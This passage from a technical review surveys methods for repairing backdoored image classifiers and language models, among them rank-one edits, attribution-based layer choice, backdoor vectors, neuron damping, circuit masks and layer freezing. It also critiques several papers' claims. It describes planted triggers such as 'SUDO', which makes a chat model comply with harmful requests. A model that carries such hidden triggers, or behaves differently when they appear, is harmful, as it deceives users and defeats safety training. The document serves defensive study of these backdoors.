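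A small invented example shows why the edit has little effect on ordinary pictures. A layer has two inputs and one output. Ordinary pictures activate the first input strongly and the second hardly at all, so C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The patch activates both inputs equally, giving k* = (1, 1) and an output of 5 when it should be 0. The edit direction C⁻¹k* is (0.01, 1) and Λ is −5/1.01, or about −4.95, so the two weights change by about −0.05 and −4.95. This lowers the output by 5 for the patched key, but by only about 0.05 for an ordinary key (1, 0).

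Real layers also contain non-linear steps, so Λ has no closed-form solution. Bau and colleagues keep the direction C⁻¹k* fixed and search for Λ by gradient descent. For an edit with several keys, they allow one direction per key or compress these into fewer directions.

*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to classifiers, and one of its tests closely resembles a backdoor repair. The image classifier CLIP mistakes household objects for iPods if someone sticks a piece of paper on them with the word "iPod" written on it. Nobody planted this behaviour, but the piece of paper works like a trigger. The researchers used one picture with the word to supply the keys and the same picture with the word blanked out to supply the values, so the edited layer responded to the word as it would to a blank label. Editing with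 this one pair corrected every error on their photographs of six objects and left accuracy on real iPods largely intact. Fine-tuning the same single layer on the same picture corrected only some of the errors. Fine-tuning from that layer onwards corrected most of them, but the network then tended to call other pictures "teapot", the class of the training picture, and it recognised fewer real iPods.

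### Choosing the layer from one pair of pictures

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) applies the rank-one edit to backdoors and adds a way to choose the layer. The paper comes from a different team than logit-margin repulsion. The defender supplies a triggered picture x̃ and the same picture without the trigger, x. In the edited layer, the keys come from x̃ and the values from x. In the airplane example, the edit makes the layer treat the patched frog as it treats the plain one.

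Yang and colleagues give two reasons why this should be easier than teaching a network something new. The persuasive one is that the right value already exists, because the network handles the clean twin correctly, and the edit only has to redirect the trigger to it. The other, which adds less than it seems to, is that a backdoored network has already been trained on the trigger, so the trigger's key lies within the span of the keys that make up C, while a new concept's key might not. C has an inverse only if the keys span every input direction, and in that case any key lies within their span, whether or not it appeared in training.

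To argue for choosing the layer, they first edited eight layers of a ResNet-18 separately and measured how much each edit reduced the network's false confidence. The results varied widely, and the best layer depended on the dataset and the type of fault. They describe earlier work as restricted to the last convolutional layer. This is only partly fair to Santurkar and colleagues, who used that layer for the iPod edit but, in their large synthetic tests, chose the layer by its results on validation images. The candidates in those tests were all fairly late layers, because earlier ones had done worse in initial trials.

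The choice of layer relies on integrated gradients, the method that averages a slope along a path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, devised it to divide responsibility for an output among the input's pixels. Pixel i receives

(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα

with the slope taken at each point x̃ + α(x − x̃) on the straight line between two pictures. Averaging matters because a slope at one end can mislead. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat until x = 2. The slope at x = 2 is zero, which would give x no responsibility at all. The average slope over the path is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the true change. A network that is almost certain a patched frog is an airplane is on a similar plateau.

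Yang and colleagues start from the triggered picture, rather than a neutral baseline such as a black picture, and end at the clean one, so the only change along the path is the removal of the trigger. They apply the formula to the neurons of each layer as well as to pixels, and estimate the integral from just two points on the path to save time.

The next step combines the attributions with the edit direction. If M is the list of attributions for a layer, the layer's score is

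‖M(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ‖

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The layer with the largest score is the one to edit. The score is meant as a stand-in for how quickly a small edit to that layer would close the gap between the network's outputs on the two pictures.

The repair then runs as a loop:

1. Measure the gap between the outputs on x and x̃.
2. Score every layer and pick the highest.
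3. Edit that layer for a set number of training rounds.
4. Measure the new gap and the accuracy lost so far. Keep the edit if the total loss is within the budget, and otherwise return the last acceptable network.
5. Repeat until the gap is small enough or the budget runs out.

The scores are recomputed each time, so successive edits can fall on different layers. In the backdoor experiments, the budget was 3% of accuracy and the target gap was 0.1%.

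### Why the sum of attributions cannot rank layers

Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions of all the pixels add up to the total change in the output, f(x) − f(x̃). In their Lemma 3, Yang and colleagues extend this to hidden layers, where each layer's attributions add up to the same total. They use this to argue that layers of very different sizes can be compared fairly.

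If the lemma is true, the sum can't show which layer to edit, because it is the same for every layer. Any ranking has to come from the edit direction and the norm. The norm depends on how a layer's total is divided among its neurons. If the output changes by 1, a layer in which four neurons contribute 0.25 each has a norm of 0.5, and a layer in which one neuron contributes everything has a norm of 1. A layer with contributions of +3 and −2 has a norm of about 3.6. The norm therefore ranks layers higher when the change is concentrated in a few neurons or when large effects cancel out.

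The lemma fails for the formula as printed. For neuron i with activity hᵢ, that formula is

Mᵢ = (hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x̃)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂hᵢ dα

For example, a network might have one input x, one hidden neuron h = relu(x − 0.5) and output f = relu(h − 0.25), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. As x increases from 0 to 1, the hidden neuron stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 0.5. The output stays at 0 until x = 0.75 and then rises to 0.25.

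| Where the formula is applied | Total change in activity | Average slope of the output | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hidden neuron h | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Output f | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

The output changes by 0.25, but the formula attributes only 0.125 of that change to the hidden layer. It multiplies the neuron's total change by a slope averaged over the whole path, including the first half, when its value was constant. Hidden neurons generally don't change at a steady rate along the path, but pixels do, so the shortcut is exact for pixels.

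The proof in the supplement to *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* does not address this point. It uses the fundamental theorem of calculus for path integrals, which requires multiplying the slope at each point along the path by the neuron's own small change there, but the printed formula takes that change outside the integral.

The correct version predates the method by eight years. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, defined a quantity called conductance that does satisfy completeness in every hidden layer. They also showed that the average slope alone, the integral in the printed formula, does not. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then proved that conductance can be written as

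Mᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂hᵢ) · (dhᵢ/dα) dα

In the example, both factors equal 1 from x = 0.75 onwards and the slope is zero before that, so the integral is 0.25, the correct value. A program can compute this by adding up slope times change over small steps. With the same number of steps, this takes no more passes through the network than the printed formula.

With this error, one layer may score higher than another merely because of where its neurons switch on along the path. The gap between the two formulas depends on how the slope and the neuron's rate of change vary together along the path, and it can have either sign. If the output were instead the smaller of h and 0.25, it would still change by 0.25, but the printed formula would give 0.375. The practical effect may be small. When Shrikumar and colleagues predicted the effect of switching off neurons in a digit classifier, a cruder formula, slope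 at the endpoint times total change, did about as well as conductance. They warned against expecting this in other networks.

The rest of the score has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues describe M(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ as a projection of the attributions onto the edit direction, but the expression is an outer product, a table of every entry of one vector times every entry of the other. Its norm is the length of M times the length of C⁻¹k*, so it does not depend on whether a layer's attributions line up with the edit. The supplement describes a different operation, multiplying M by C to the power −½, which gives extra weight to directions that ordinary activity seldom uses and can rank layers differently.

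Both versions are also sensitive to the scale of a layer's inputs. Suppose we double all the activations entering a layer and halve that layer's weights. The network still computes the same function, and the attributions at the layer's output are unchanged. But k* doubles and C quadruples, so C⁻¹k* is halved, and so is the layer's score. The other layers keep their scores, so a different layer may now rank first.

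Yang and colleagues tested the score by editing every candidate layer in twelve networks and checking whether the top-scoring layer was the best one to edit. It was in four of five ResNet-18s, four of five ResNet-34s and one of two EfficientNet-B4s. These networks have 8, 16 and 12 candidate layers respectively, so a random choice would be right about 13%, 6% and 8% of the time. The score is therefore informative, though twelve networks is a small sample and this is only one test of whether localisation guides editing in general. A defender with a small network could instead try every layer. Santurkar and colleagues needed little more than a minute per edit on an older graphics card, so editing all eight layers of a ResNet-18 would take around ten minutes.

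### Results

The main experiments use ResNet-18 classifiers with a half-transparent Firefox logo as the trigger. The attacker poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 0.1% of the ImageNet training images. Numbers in brackets give how many cleansed samples each method used.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no repair | 93.67% | 99.94% | 69.05% | 87.24% |
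| Fine-tuning (1) | 90.83% | 73.07% | 65.95% | 79.91% |
| Fine-tuning (10) | 91.57% | 30.14% | 68.66% | 33.73% |
| Fine-tuning (20) | 91.58% | 13.22% | 68.42% | 21.86% |
| Neuron pruning (20) | 89.70% | 12.19% | 65.59% | 13.81% |
| P-ClArC (20) | 89.97% | 6.21% | 65.42% | 8.09% |
| A-ClArC (20) | 92.53% | 6.32% | 67.17% | 8.73% |
| Rank-one edit, last layer (1) | 92.93% | 2.57% | 67.87% | 3.01% |
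| Rank-one edit, chosen layers (1) | 93.65% | 1.34% | 66.77% | 1.61% |
| Rank-one edit, chosen layers (20) | 93.61% | 0.26% | 68.84% | 0.12% |

P-ClArC and A-ClArC add modules to the network to counteract an unwanted visual feature. The pruning baseline comes from Neural Cleanse, a 2019 defence. The fine-tuning baseline retrains only the last convolutional layer, which makes it a weaker baseline than fine-tuning the whole network. The table includes neither feature shift tuning nor adversarial neuron pruning.

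The method almost eliminates the CIFAR-10 backdoor using a single pair of images, and it lowers accuracy by only 0.02 points. Most of the improvement comes from the rank-one edit rather than the choice of layer. Fine-tuning the last convolutional layer on one sample leaves the attack success rate at 73%, while applying the rank-one edit to only the last layer reduces it to 2.6%. Choosing layers adaptively lowers it by another 1.2 points.

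On ImageNet with one pair, the adaptive version is less accurate than editing the fixed last layer (66.77% against 67.87%) but has a lower ASR (1.61% against 3.01%). The two tie at 0.949 on Reese and colleagues' fidelity measure. The loop may be part of the reason for the lower accuracy, since it keeps editing while the gap is too large and some of the 3% budget remains. With 20 pairs, the loss of accuracy shrinks to 0.2 points.

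The results favour the adaptive choice more with a second trigger, a Phoenix logo. With one pair on ImageNet, the adaptive choice reduced ASR from 78.2% to 6.2% and kept 66.7% accuracy, while editing the last layer reduced ASR to 15.2% and kept 66.1% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were almost equal, and ASR was 0.7% with the adaptive choice and 4.5% with last-layer editing.

The repair also works on variants of the trigger it was built from. Yang and colleagues trained one network on logos at four opacity levels, from 0.3 to 1, and repaired it with a single picture. The repair cut ASR from at least 95% at every level to between 5% and 8%. In another network, the logo could appear in five positions. A repair based on one picture with the logo at the bottom right left an ASR of 6.4% there and 9% to 9.5% in the three other positions the paper reports. A convolutional layer uses the same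 weights everywhere in the picture, so an edit to its response at one position applies at all of them. Pruning left an ASR of 27% to 37% in these tests.

### What the method requires

The method needs a triggered picture and a copy of it without the trigger. The methods that search the whole network for suspicious neurons do not need the trigger, and neither does feature shift tuning. A defender might find a triggered picture after the network makes a strange mistake in use, but would then have to make the clean copy. Yang and colleagues did this by hand for a medical dataset in which coloured patches appeared next to some benign skin lesions. The network had learned to associate the patches with "benign", so they covered the patches with skin copied from elsewhere in the same picture. Before the repair, the network correctly classified 87.5% of benign lesions with patches but only 61.5%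 of those without. After a repair with ten pairs of pictures, the figures were 62.5% and 61.0%. The method compares whole pictures, so the defender does not have to mark the exact pixels of the trigger for the edit.

The method also needs more data than "one cleansed sample" suggests. The loop needs labelled clean images to measure how much each edit reduces accuracy. C must be computed from many more keys than one pair can supply, because a layer with 512 input channels needs at least 512 independent keys before C has an inverse. Santurkar and colleagues computed theirs from an entire test set.

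Not knowing the trigger may lead to only a modest extra loss of accuracy. Against a blended attack at the same 1% poisoning rate, also on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, feature shift tuning reduced ASR to 0.2% and accuracy from 95.1% to 93.6%. It used about 1,000 labelled clean images and no triggered ones. The rank-one edit with 20 pairs reached a similar ASR and lost only 0.06 points of accuracy. The triggers and the starting networks differed, so the comparison is rough.

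Yang and colleagues tested only the blend attack, using their two logos. They chose it because it biases the network strongly towards the target class, and they expect success against it to carry over to stealthier attacks. Their results don't establish this, because a logo produces similar keys in every picture, which is the situation that best suits a rank-one edit. An attack that warps the whole image, or generates a new trigger for each picture, could produce keys that point in many directions, and an edit built from one pair might miss most of them. Min and colleagues did test a warping attack, as well as two attacks that leave the training labels correct. Feature shift tuning brought the ASR of all three below 2% on CIFAR-10 at every poisoning rate they tried.

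## Choosing layers, attention heads and neurons to repair in language models

A language model offers far more places to repair than an image classifier. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, about a thousand attention heads and some 350,000 feed-forward neurons. Researchers who favour local repair argue that a backdoor uses only a tiny fraction of these parts, and that those parts do little else. In *SafeSeek*, for example, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe backdoors as "highly sparse circuits" that are separate from the parts behind the model's general abilities. In *Plato's Form*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that the lower layers handle vocabulary and grammar, so heavy changes there make the output less coherent. They think backdoors sit mostly in the intermediate layers, where the model forms higher-level associations.

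### Scoring attention heads

*Backdoor Attribution*, the source of the "Current year: 2024" example, looks for the responsible attention heads. Yu and colleagues planted three kinds of backdoor in each of their two chat models:

- Fixed output: the backdoor in that example, which makes the model refuse any request.
- Label modification: lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around a news article make the model confuse the categories "Sports" and "World".
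- Jailbreak: the word "SUDO" anywhere in a harmful request makes the model comply.

Yu and colleagues began with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. They trained one for each layer to distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones using the hidden state at the last token. Accuracy was between 90% and 100% from the first layer onwards, compared with 50% for guessing. They then applied each probe to the other layers. From the third layer up, a probe worked almost perfectly on the layers next to its own, and beyond layer 17 the probes also worked on one another's layers. They conclude that the model refines the trigger's signal layer by layer until it reaches a stable form that drives the output.

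The probes give little guidance for repair. A clean model given a request that starts with "Current year: 2024" would probably also encode the phrase in its activations, and Yu and colleagues report no probes on clean models. A defender also cannot use a probe that succeeds at every layer to choose which layer to change.

The next step does involve an intervention. The researchers use activation patching to score each head by how much more likely its triggered average makes the backdoored answer on clean inputs:

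score of head j in layer i = average over clean inputs x of [ P(y′ | x, aᵢⱼ = āᵢⱼ)^(1/|y′|) − P(y′ | x)^(1/|y′|) ]

Here aᵢⱼ is the head's output at the last token, āᵢⱼ its average over 96 triggered inputs, y′ the backdoored answer and |y′| the number of tokens in it. The exponent turns the probability of the whole answer into a typical probability per token, so long and short answers are comparable. The score also takes less compute than attack success rate (ASR), because one pass through the model gives the probability of every token in a known answer, while measuring ASR requires generating the answer token by token.

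A high score can still correspond to a tiny change in behaviour. Suppose the refusal has ten tokens and a head raises the probability per token from 0.1 to 0.3. The score is 0.2, which is about the highest any head in Llama reached, but the probability of the complete refusal rises only from one in ten billion to about six in a million.

To check the ranking, Yu and colleagues set the highest-scoring heads to zero on triggered inputs and measured ASR.

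| Model and backdoor | No heads zeroed | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | Share of ASR removed by zeroing 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, label modification | 100% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% | 90% |
| Llama-2-7B, fixed output | 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% | 30% |
| Llama-2-7B, jailbreak | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% | 95% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, label modification | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% | 67% |
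| Qwen-2.5-7B, fixed output | 100% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, jailbreak | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% | 31% |

The paper's main claim is that ablating about 3% of the attention heads reduces the attack success rate (ASR) by over 90%. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version, retitled *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues), repeats this claim. The table supports it in only two of six cases, both on Llama. The fixed-output backdoor largely survived in both models, and in Qwen it succeeded more often with 32 heads zeroed than with 16.

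One likely reason is that the scores cover only attention heads. The attacker's adapter also changed the feed-forward matrices in every layer, and zeroing heads leaves those changes in place.

Yu and colleagues do not report clean accuracy after ablation, so general damage to the model could explain some of the drop in ASR. In the fixed-output and label tests, a model that produces gibberish counts as repaired. The jailbreak test is more convincing because it counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so Llama must have refused almost all the triggered requests. It might also have started refusing harmless ones. A later re-evaluation of the method uses a richer metric.

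### Subtracting a backdoor vector

The same 32 heads gave much better results when Yu and colleagues used them in another way. They added the heads' triggered averages together into one "backdoor vector":

V = sum of āᵢⱼ over the 32 highest-scoring heads

They then added V to the residual stream of a clean input, or subtracted it from the residual stream of a triggered input, at the last token in a single layer. As a control, they built vectors from 32 randomly chosen heads.

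| Model and backdoor | ASR on clean inputs with V added | ASR on triggered inputs | Same, with V subtracted | Same, with a random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, label modification | 48.4% | 100% | 1.6% | 92.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, fixed output | 66.0% | 100% | 4.7% | 89.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, jailbreak | 85.2% | 75.8% | 0.4% | 71.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, label modification | 100% | 91.9% | 0% | 89.7% |
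| Qwen-2.5-7B, fixed output | 48.1% | 100% | 25.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, jailbreak | 26.6% | 78.9% | 55.9% | 73.1% |

Subtraction brought ASR below 5% in four of the six cases, including Llama's fixed-output backdoor, which zeroing the heads had barely weakened. Subtracting the vector in the middle of the network may work better because it counteracts everything that pushes the residual stream in that direction, whereas zeroing a head removes only that head's contribution. The random vectors had little effect, so the heads' scores carry information about the backdoor.

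These results are from the best layer for each case, and finding that layer requires testing on triggered inputs. In Llama, adding the vector worked best at layers 3 and 5, and subtracting it worked best at layers 16 and 17. Neither had much effect after layer 27. The highest-scoring head for the fixed-output backdoor is in layer 30, so a defender who chose the layer by that score would have had little effect.

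The vector also contains each head's entire average output on triggered inputs, including the part it would also produce on ordinary inputs. The difference between triggered and clean averages would isolate the trigger's effect better. The results don't show how subtracting the vector changes ordinary answers, which matters because a defender who can't recognise triggered inputs would have to subtract it on every input. The method also doesn't change any weights, so the backdoor remains if someone runs the model without the subtraction. A permanent repair would have to remove the direction from the weights.

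### Protecting the lower layers

Chen and colleagues' method, ProtoPurify, edits the weights and is meant for a service that repairs models for many customers. The defender does not know the trigger, the planted behaviour or the model's task, but has a clean copy of the public model that the attacker started from.

Before receiving a suspicious model, the defender plants many known backdoors in copies of the public model. For each one, they also train a clean twin on the same data with the same settings, and subtract the twin's weights from the backdoored model's. The average of these differences is a prototype, an estimate of how backdoors tend to change the weights. The clean twin is needed to remove the changes due to learning the task. When Chen and colleagues left it out, the repaired models' accuracy on a dataset of emotional texts fell to between 0% and 24%.

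For a suspicious model, the defender subtracts the public model's weights to get the total change w, and picks the prototype p that points in the most similar direction. Each layer l then gets a score:

s_l = |cos(w_l, p_l)|

The cosine is 1 when the layer's weight change points the same way as the prototype's and 0 when the two are perpendicular. Scores tend to be low and steady in the lowest layers and then rise sharply. The boundary is the lowest layer that meets two conditions:

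s_l ≥ μ + κσ  and  s_l − s_{l−1} ≥ εσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the lowest m layers, and the defender chooses κ, ε and m. The following scores are invented.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.145 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Rise from the layer below | – | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.065 | 0.01 |

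With m = 4, the mean is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.01. If κ = 3 and ε = 2, the boundary layer needs a score of at least 0.14 and a rise of at least 0.02. The scores of layers 2 and 4 rise enough but are too low. Layer 6's score is high enough but rises too little. Layer 7 meets both conditions, so the defender protects layers 1 to 6 and purifies the rest. With ε = 1, the boundary would be layer 6. Chen and colleagues don't report the values they used, which makes their boundaries hard to reproduce.

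Above the boundary, the defender splits each matrix's change ΔW into simple components by singular value decomposition:

ΔW = Σᵢ λᵢ aᵢ bᵢᵀ

Each component aᵢbᵢᵀ responds to one input direction and produces one output direction, and λᵢ is its strength. The defender compares every component with the matching part of the prototype by multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding the products. If the absolute value of this sum is unusually large for that matrix, the defender multiplies λᵢ by 1 − α. Chen and colleagues recommend an α between 0.9 and 1, which removes nearly all of the component, and accuracy quickly collapses when α exceeds 1.

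They tested the method on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with five text-classification datasets, and left out any prototype built from the dataset under test. The table shows their results averaged over the datasets. BadNet uses a single trigger, CBA requires several triggers in different parts of the prompt, and VPI uses a topic as its trigger instead of a fixed phrase. BadEdit is the weight-editing attack.

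| Attack | Llama3-8B: ASR | Llama3-8B: clean accuracy | Mistral-7B: ASR | Mistral-7B: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100% → 8.4% | 87.7% → 85.0% | 86.7% → 12.0% | 85.4% → 83.9% |
| BadEdit | 89.1% → 9.2% | 65.0% → 70.3% | 96.4% → 9.4% | 70.8% → 66.4% |
| CBA | 99.9% → 9.7% | 92.6% → 89.3% | 93.6% → 14.0% | 91.4% → 88.8% |
| VPI | 99.8% → 13.0% | 84.2% → 79.0% | 98.6% → 21.8% | 83.0% → 81.7% |

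This is a large and fairly consistent effect for a method that works without access to the trigger, but it falls short of the abstract's summary of an ASR below 10% with less than a 3% drop in accuracy. ASR ended below 10% in 16 of the 40 combinations of model, attack and dataset, and the highest was 33%. On conversational tasks, prototypes built from classification data reduced the ASR of three attacks to 6–9%. Applying the method to two clean models lowered their accuracy by 1.6 and 2.6 points.

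For the CBA attack on Llama3-8B, the rule set the boundary at layer 4 on one dataset and layer 6 on another. Both this model and Mistral-7B have 32 layers, so boundaries this low leave at least 26 layers open to editing. When Chen and colleagues tried other boundaries, protecting more layers raised accuracy but weakened the repair. The boundary therefore sets the trade-off between accuracy and repair strength, while the choice of components inside each matrix makes the edit selective.

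Chen and colleagues also used the components' match with the prototype to investigate which kind of matrix stores a backdoor. For CBA, the average match was higher than in clean models by 0.107 in the feed-forward blocks but only 0.004 in attention, which would help explain why zeroing heads often fails. However, for BadEdit, which writes its backdoor into feed-forward matrices, the increases were almost equal, at 1.653 and 1.590, so a strong match with the prototype is poor evidence of where a backdoor is.

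### Damping a few feed-forward neurons

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents DeCNIP, a method that looks for individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks. It targets backdoors that make a chat model obey harmful requests. DeCNIP first searches for token strings that have the same effect as the unknown trigger, then uses them to find which neurons react.

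In current language models, a feed-forward block has three matrices:

output = (σ(x W_gate) ⊙ (x W_in)) W_out

Two matrices, W_gate and W_in, expand the input x in parallel. The output of W_gate passes through a non-linear function σ and then scales the output of W_in entry by entry. W_out compresses the result. DeCNIP treats each output of each matrix as a neuron. Each neuron's baseline is halfway between its average activity on benign requests and its average on harmful requests without a trigger. DeCNIP compares this baseline with the neuron's average on harmful requests with a trigger.

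A neuron qualifies if its activity is positive both with and without the trigger, and the trigger raises it by more than both η and a fraction λ of the baseline. In W_in and W_out, a neuron also qualifies if the trigger flips the sign of its activity and changes it by more than η. Li and colleagues used η = 1 and λ = 0.25 for Llama-2-7B. The table applies those thresholds to five invented neurons.

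| Neuron | Benign | Harmful | Baseline | Harmful with trigger | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | Yes, up by 1.5 and by 75% |
| B | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.5 | No, up by only 19% |
| C | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.9 | Yes, except in W_gate |
| D | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | No, the activity falls |
| E | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | Yes, up by 2.0 and by 100% |

The rule misses a neuron that helps the model refuse if the trigger works by silencing it, as it might with D. The trigger doesn't affect E, which responds to harmful content, but the rule still selects it because the baseline mixes harmful requests with benign ones. Comparing each harmful request with and without the trigger, as trigger-activated change does for inputs to image classifiers, would avoid this error.

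The rule selected between 0.04% and 0.13% of neurons, depending on the model and the attack. Li and colleagues tested the repaired models on 712 new harmful requests with the original triggers, and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The table shows averages across four attacks.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | HumanEval before | HumanEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 10.5% | 11.3% | 10.7% |
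| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 0.2% | 49.0% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 0.3% | 45.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 1.5% | 74.8% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 0.2% | 80.8% | 79.2% |

DeCNIP reduced average ASR from 65.2% to 2.5%. The best of seven rival defences, fine-tuning on safety data, left an average of 22.6%. Fine-tuning matched DeCNIP on Qwen2.5-7B, but only by reducing the HumanEval score from 74.8% to 0.4%. DeCNIP's largest loss was on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, where Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 7.9 to 7.2 out of 10. On the much larger Llama-2-70B, DeCNIP reduced average ASR from 56.5% to 7.3%.

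Although its name suggests pruning, the method multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a damping factor α. The results depend heavily on α. These are the figures for the attack that uses the phrase "Discussing OpenAI".

| α | Llama-3.1-8B: ASR | Llama-3.1-8B: HumanEval | Qwen3-8B: ASR | Qwen3-8B: HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full removal) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
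| 0.1 | 1.0% | 47.9% | 4.7% | 79.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 48.5% | 41.7% | 79.5% |
| 0.5 | 15.3% | 48.8% | 68.5% | 80.2% |
| 1 (no repair) | 86.5% | 48.9% | 78.5% | 81.0% |

Removing the selected neurons, about one in a thousand, destroyed both models' ability to write code. This is evidence against the claim that a backdoor's parts do little else. The repair works because weakening these neurons harms the backdoor more than it harms ordinary tasks. For Qwen3-8B, only a narrow range of α works well. The attack still succeeds 42% of the time at α = 0.25, and the model can hardly program at α = 0.01. The paper lists α as 0.01 in its settings, but its main results match those for 0.1, so anyone who copies the method should use 0.1.

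### Learning which parts to remove

Zeroing the top-ranked heads and damping the selected neurons both depend on scores that treat each part separately, so they can miss parts that back each other up or only work together. In *SafeSeek*, Yu and colleagues, a team that overlaps with that of *Backdoor Attribution*, choose all the parts together by training a mask. The parts can be single weights, neurons, heads or whole layers. Each part u has an adjustable number z_u, which determines whether it stays:

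m_u = sigmoid(z_u), and the part stays on if m_u > 0.5

An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the researchers use the hard switch when they run the model but compute gradients as if it were the smooth value m_u.

For backdoors, the method trains two masks at once, as the invertible-mask method for image classifiers does. One mask defines a clean network, which is trained to give the original model's trigger-free answer whether or not the trigger is present. The other defines a backdoor circuit, which is trained to give the attacker's answer on triggered inputs and fail on clean ones. A penalty keeps the circuit small and discourages overlap between the two. Removing a circuit that made up 0.42% of the model reduced ASR from 100% to 0.4% and kept over 99% of the model's general performance. This is the best evidence in this group that a backdoor is both small and separable. But the training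 uses triggered inputs, so a defender must already know the trigger or have a good substitute.

### Freezing layers before fine-tuning

A defender who controls the fine-tuning can use layer selection to hinder a backdoor from forming in the first place. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, choose the layers before training starts, without knowing what the fine-tuning data will be. They use centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similarly two layers represent the same set of inputs, and average it over each layer's neighbours:

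δ_l = average of CKA(X_l, X_{l+j}) over j = −k, …, −1, 1, …, k

X_l holds layer l's activity on the inputs, and k sets how many neighbours to include on each side. A low δ_l means the representation changes sharply around layer l. Liu and colleagues call the layers with the lowest values critical. To test whether fine-tuning relies on these layers, they fine-tuned several models on ordinary tasks, then restored the original weights in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the loss rose. The loss generally rose most when the restored layers were around the critical ones. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rank correlation between δ_l and the loss after replacement was between −0.84 and −0.88 on five datasets.

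The backdoor test used three chat models fine-tuned on 107 harmful instructions. Half of the instructions contained a nonsense trigger phrase and had harmful answers, and the rest had safe answers. Separate runs froze no layers, the five least critical layers or the five most critical ones. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to triggered requests.

| Model | ASR, nothing frozen | ASR, five least critical layers frozen | ASR, five most critical layers frozen |
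|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35.0% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 22.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 74.3% | 51.7% | 42.7% |

The choice of layers mattered in all three models, but freezing any five layers gave much of the benefit. In Phi-3-Mini, the backdoor still worked in over 40% of cases, so training had still implanted it in the unfrozen layers.

Freezing probably also slows legitimate learning. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained only the five critical layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary data, and the loss fell almost as fast as when they trained the whole model. A user who wants to teach the model something new would therefore most want to train those layers. Freezing also cannot help someone who downloads a model that already has a backdoor, because it only keeps the frozen layers as they are.

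## Removing a backdoor direction from the weights of many layers

Yu and colleagues subtracted a backdoor vector at run time, which left the backdoor in the weights. Related methods edit the weights themselves. They represent the backdoor as a direction, either in the model's activations or in the weight changes made by fine-tuning, and remove that direction from the weights. Because many layers can contribute to one direction, these methods make a small change to each of many layers instead of a large change to one.

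Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which is a running sum. If twenty layers each push this sum a little towards the planted behaviour, repairing one leaves the other nineteen still doing so. To stop the model from moving in that direction, the defender has to change every matrix whose output is added to the sum. In each transformer block, these are the attention output matrix and the feed-forward output matrix.

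Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, removed a backdoor direction from the weights of 33 image classifiers with working backdoors. They averaged the change in activations that the trigger caused at each layer, chose the direction from one layer, and removed it from the embedding and from every attention and feed-forward output matrix. Average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Only the blended trigger on CIFAR-100 still worked. The researchers used the trigger to find the direction and did not intend the procedure as a defence, but their results show that one direction can be necessary for a backdoor across a whole network.

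### Orthogonal projection

Let W be a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream, and b a backdoor direction of length 1. The row vector bᵀW gives the amount by which each input moves the output along b. Orthogonal projection subtracts exactly that part:

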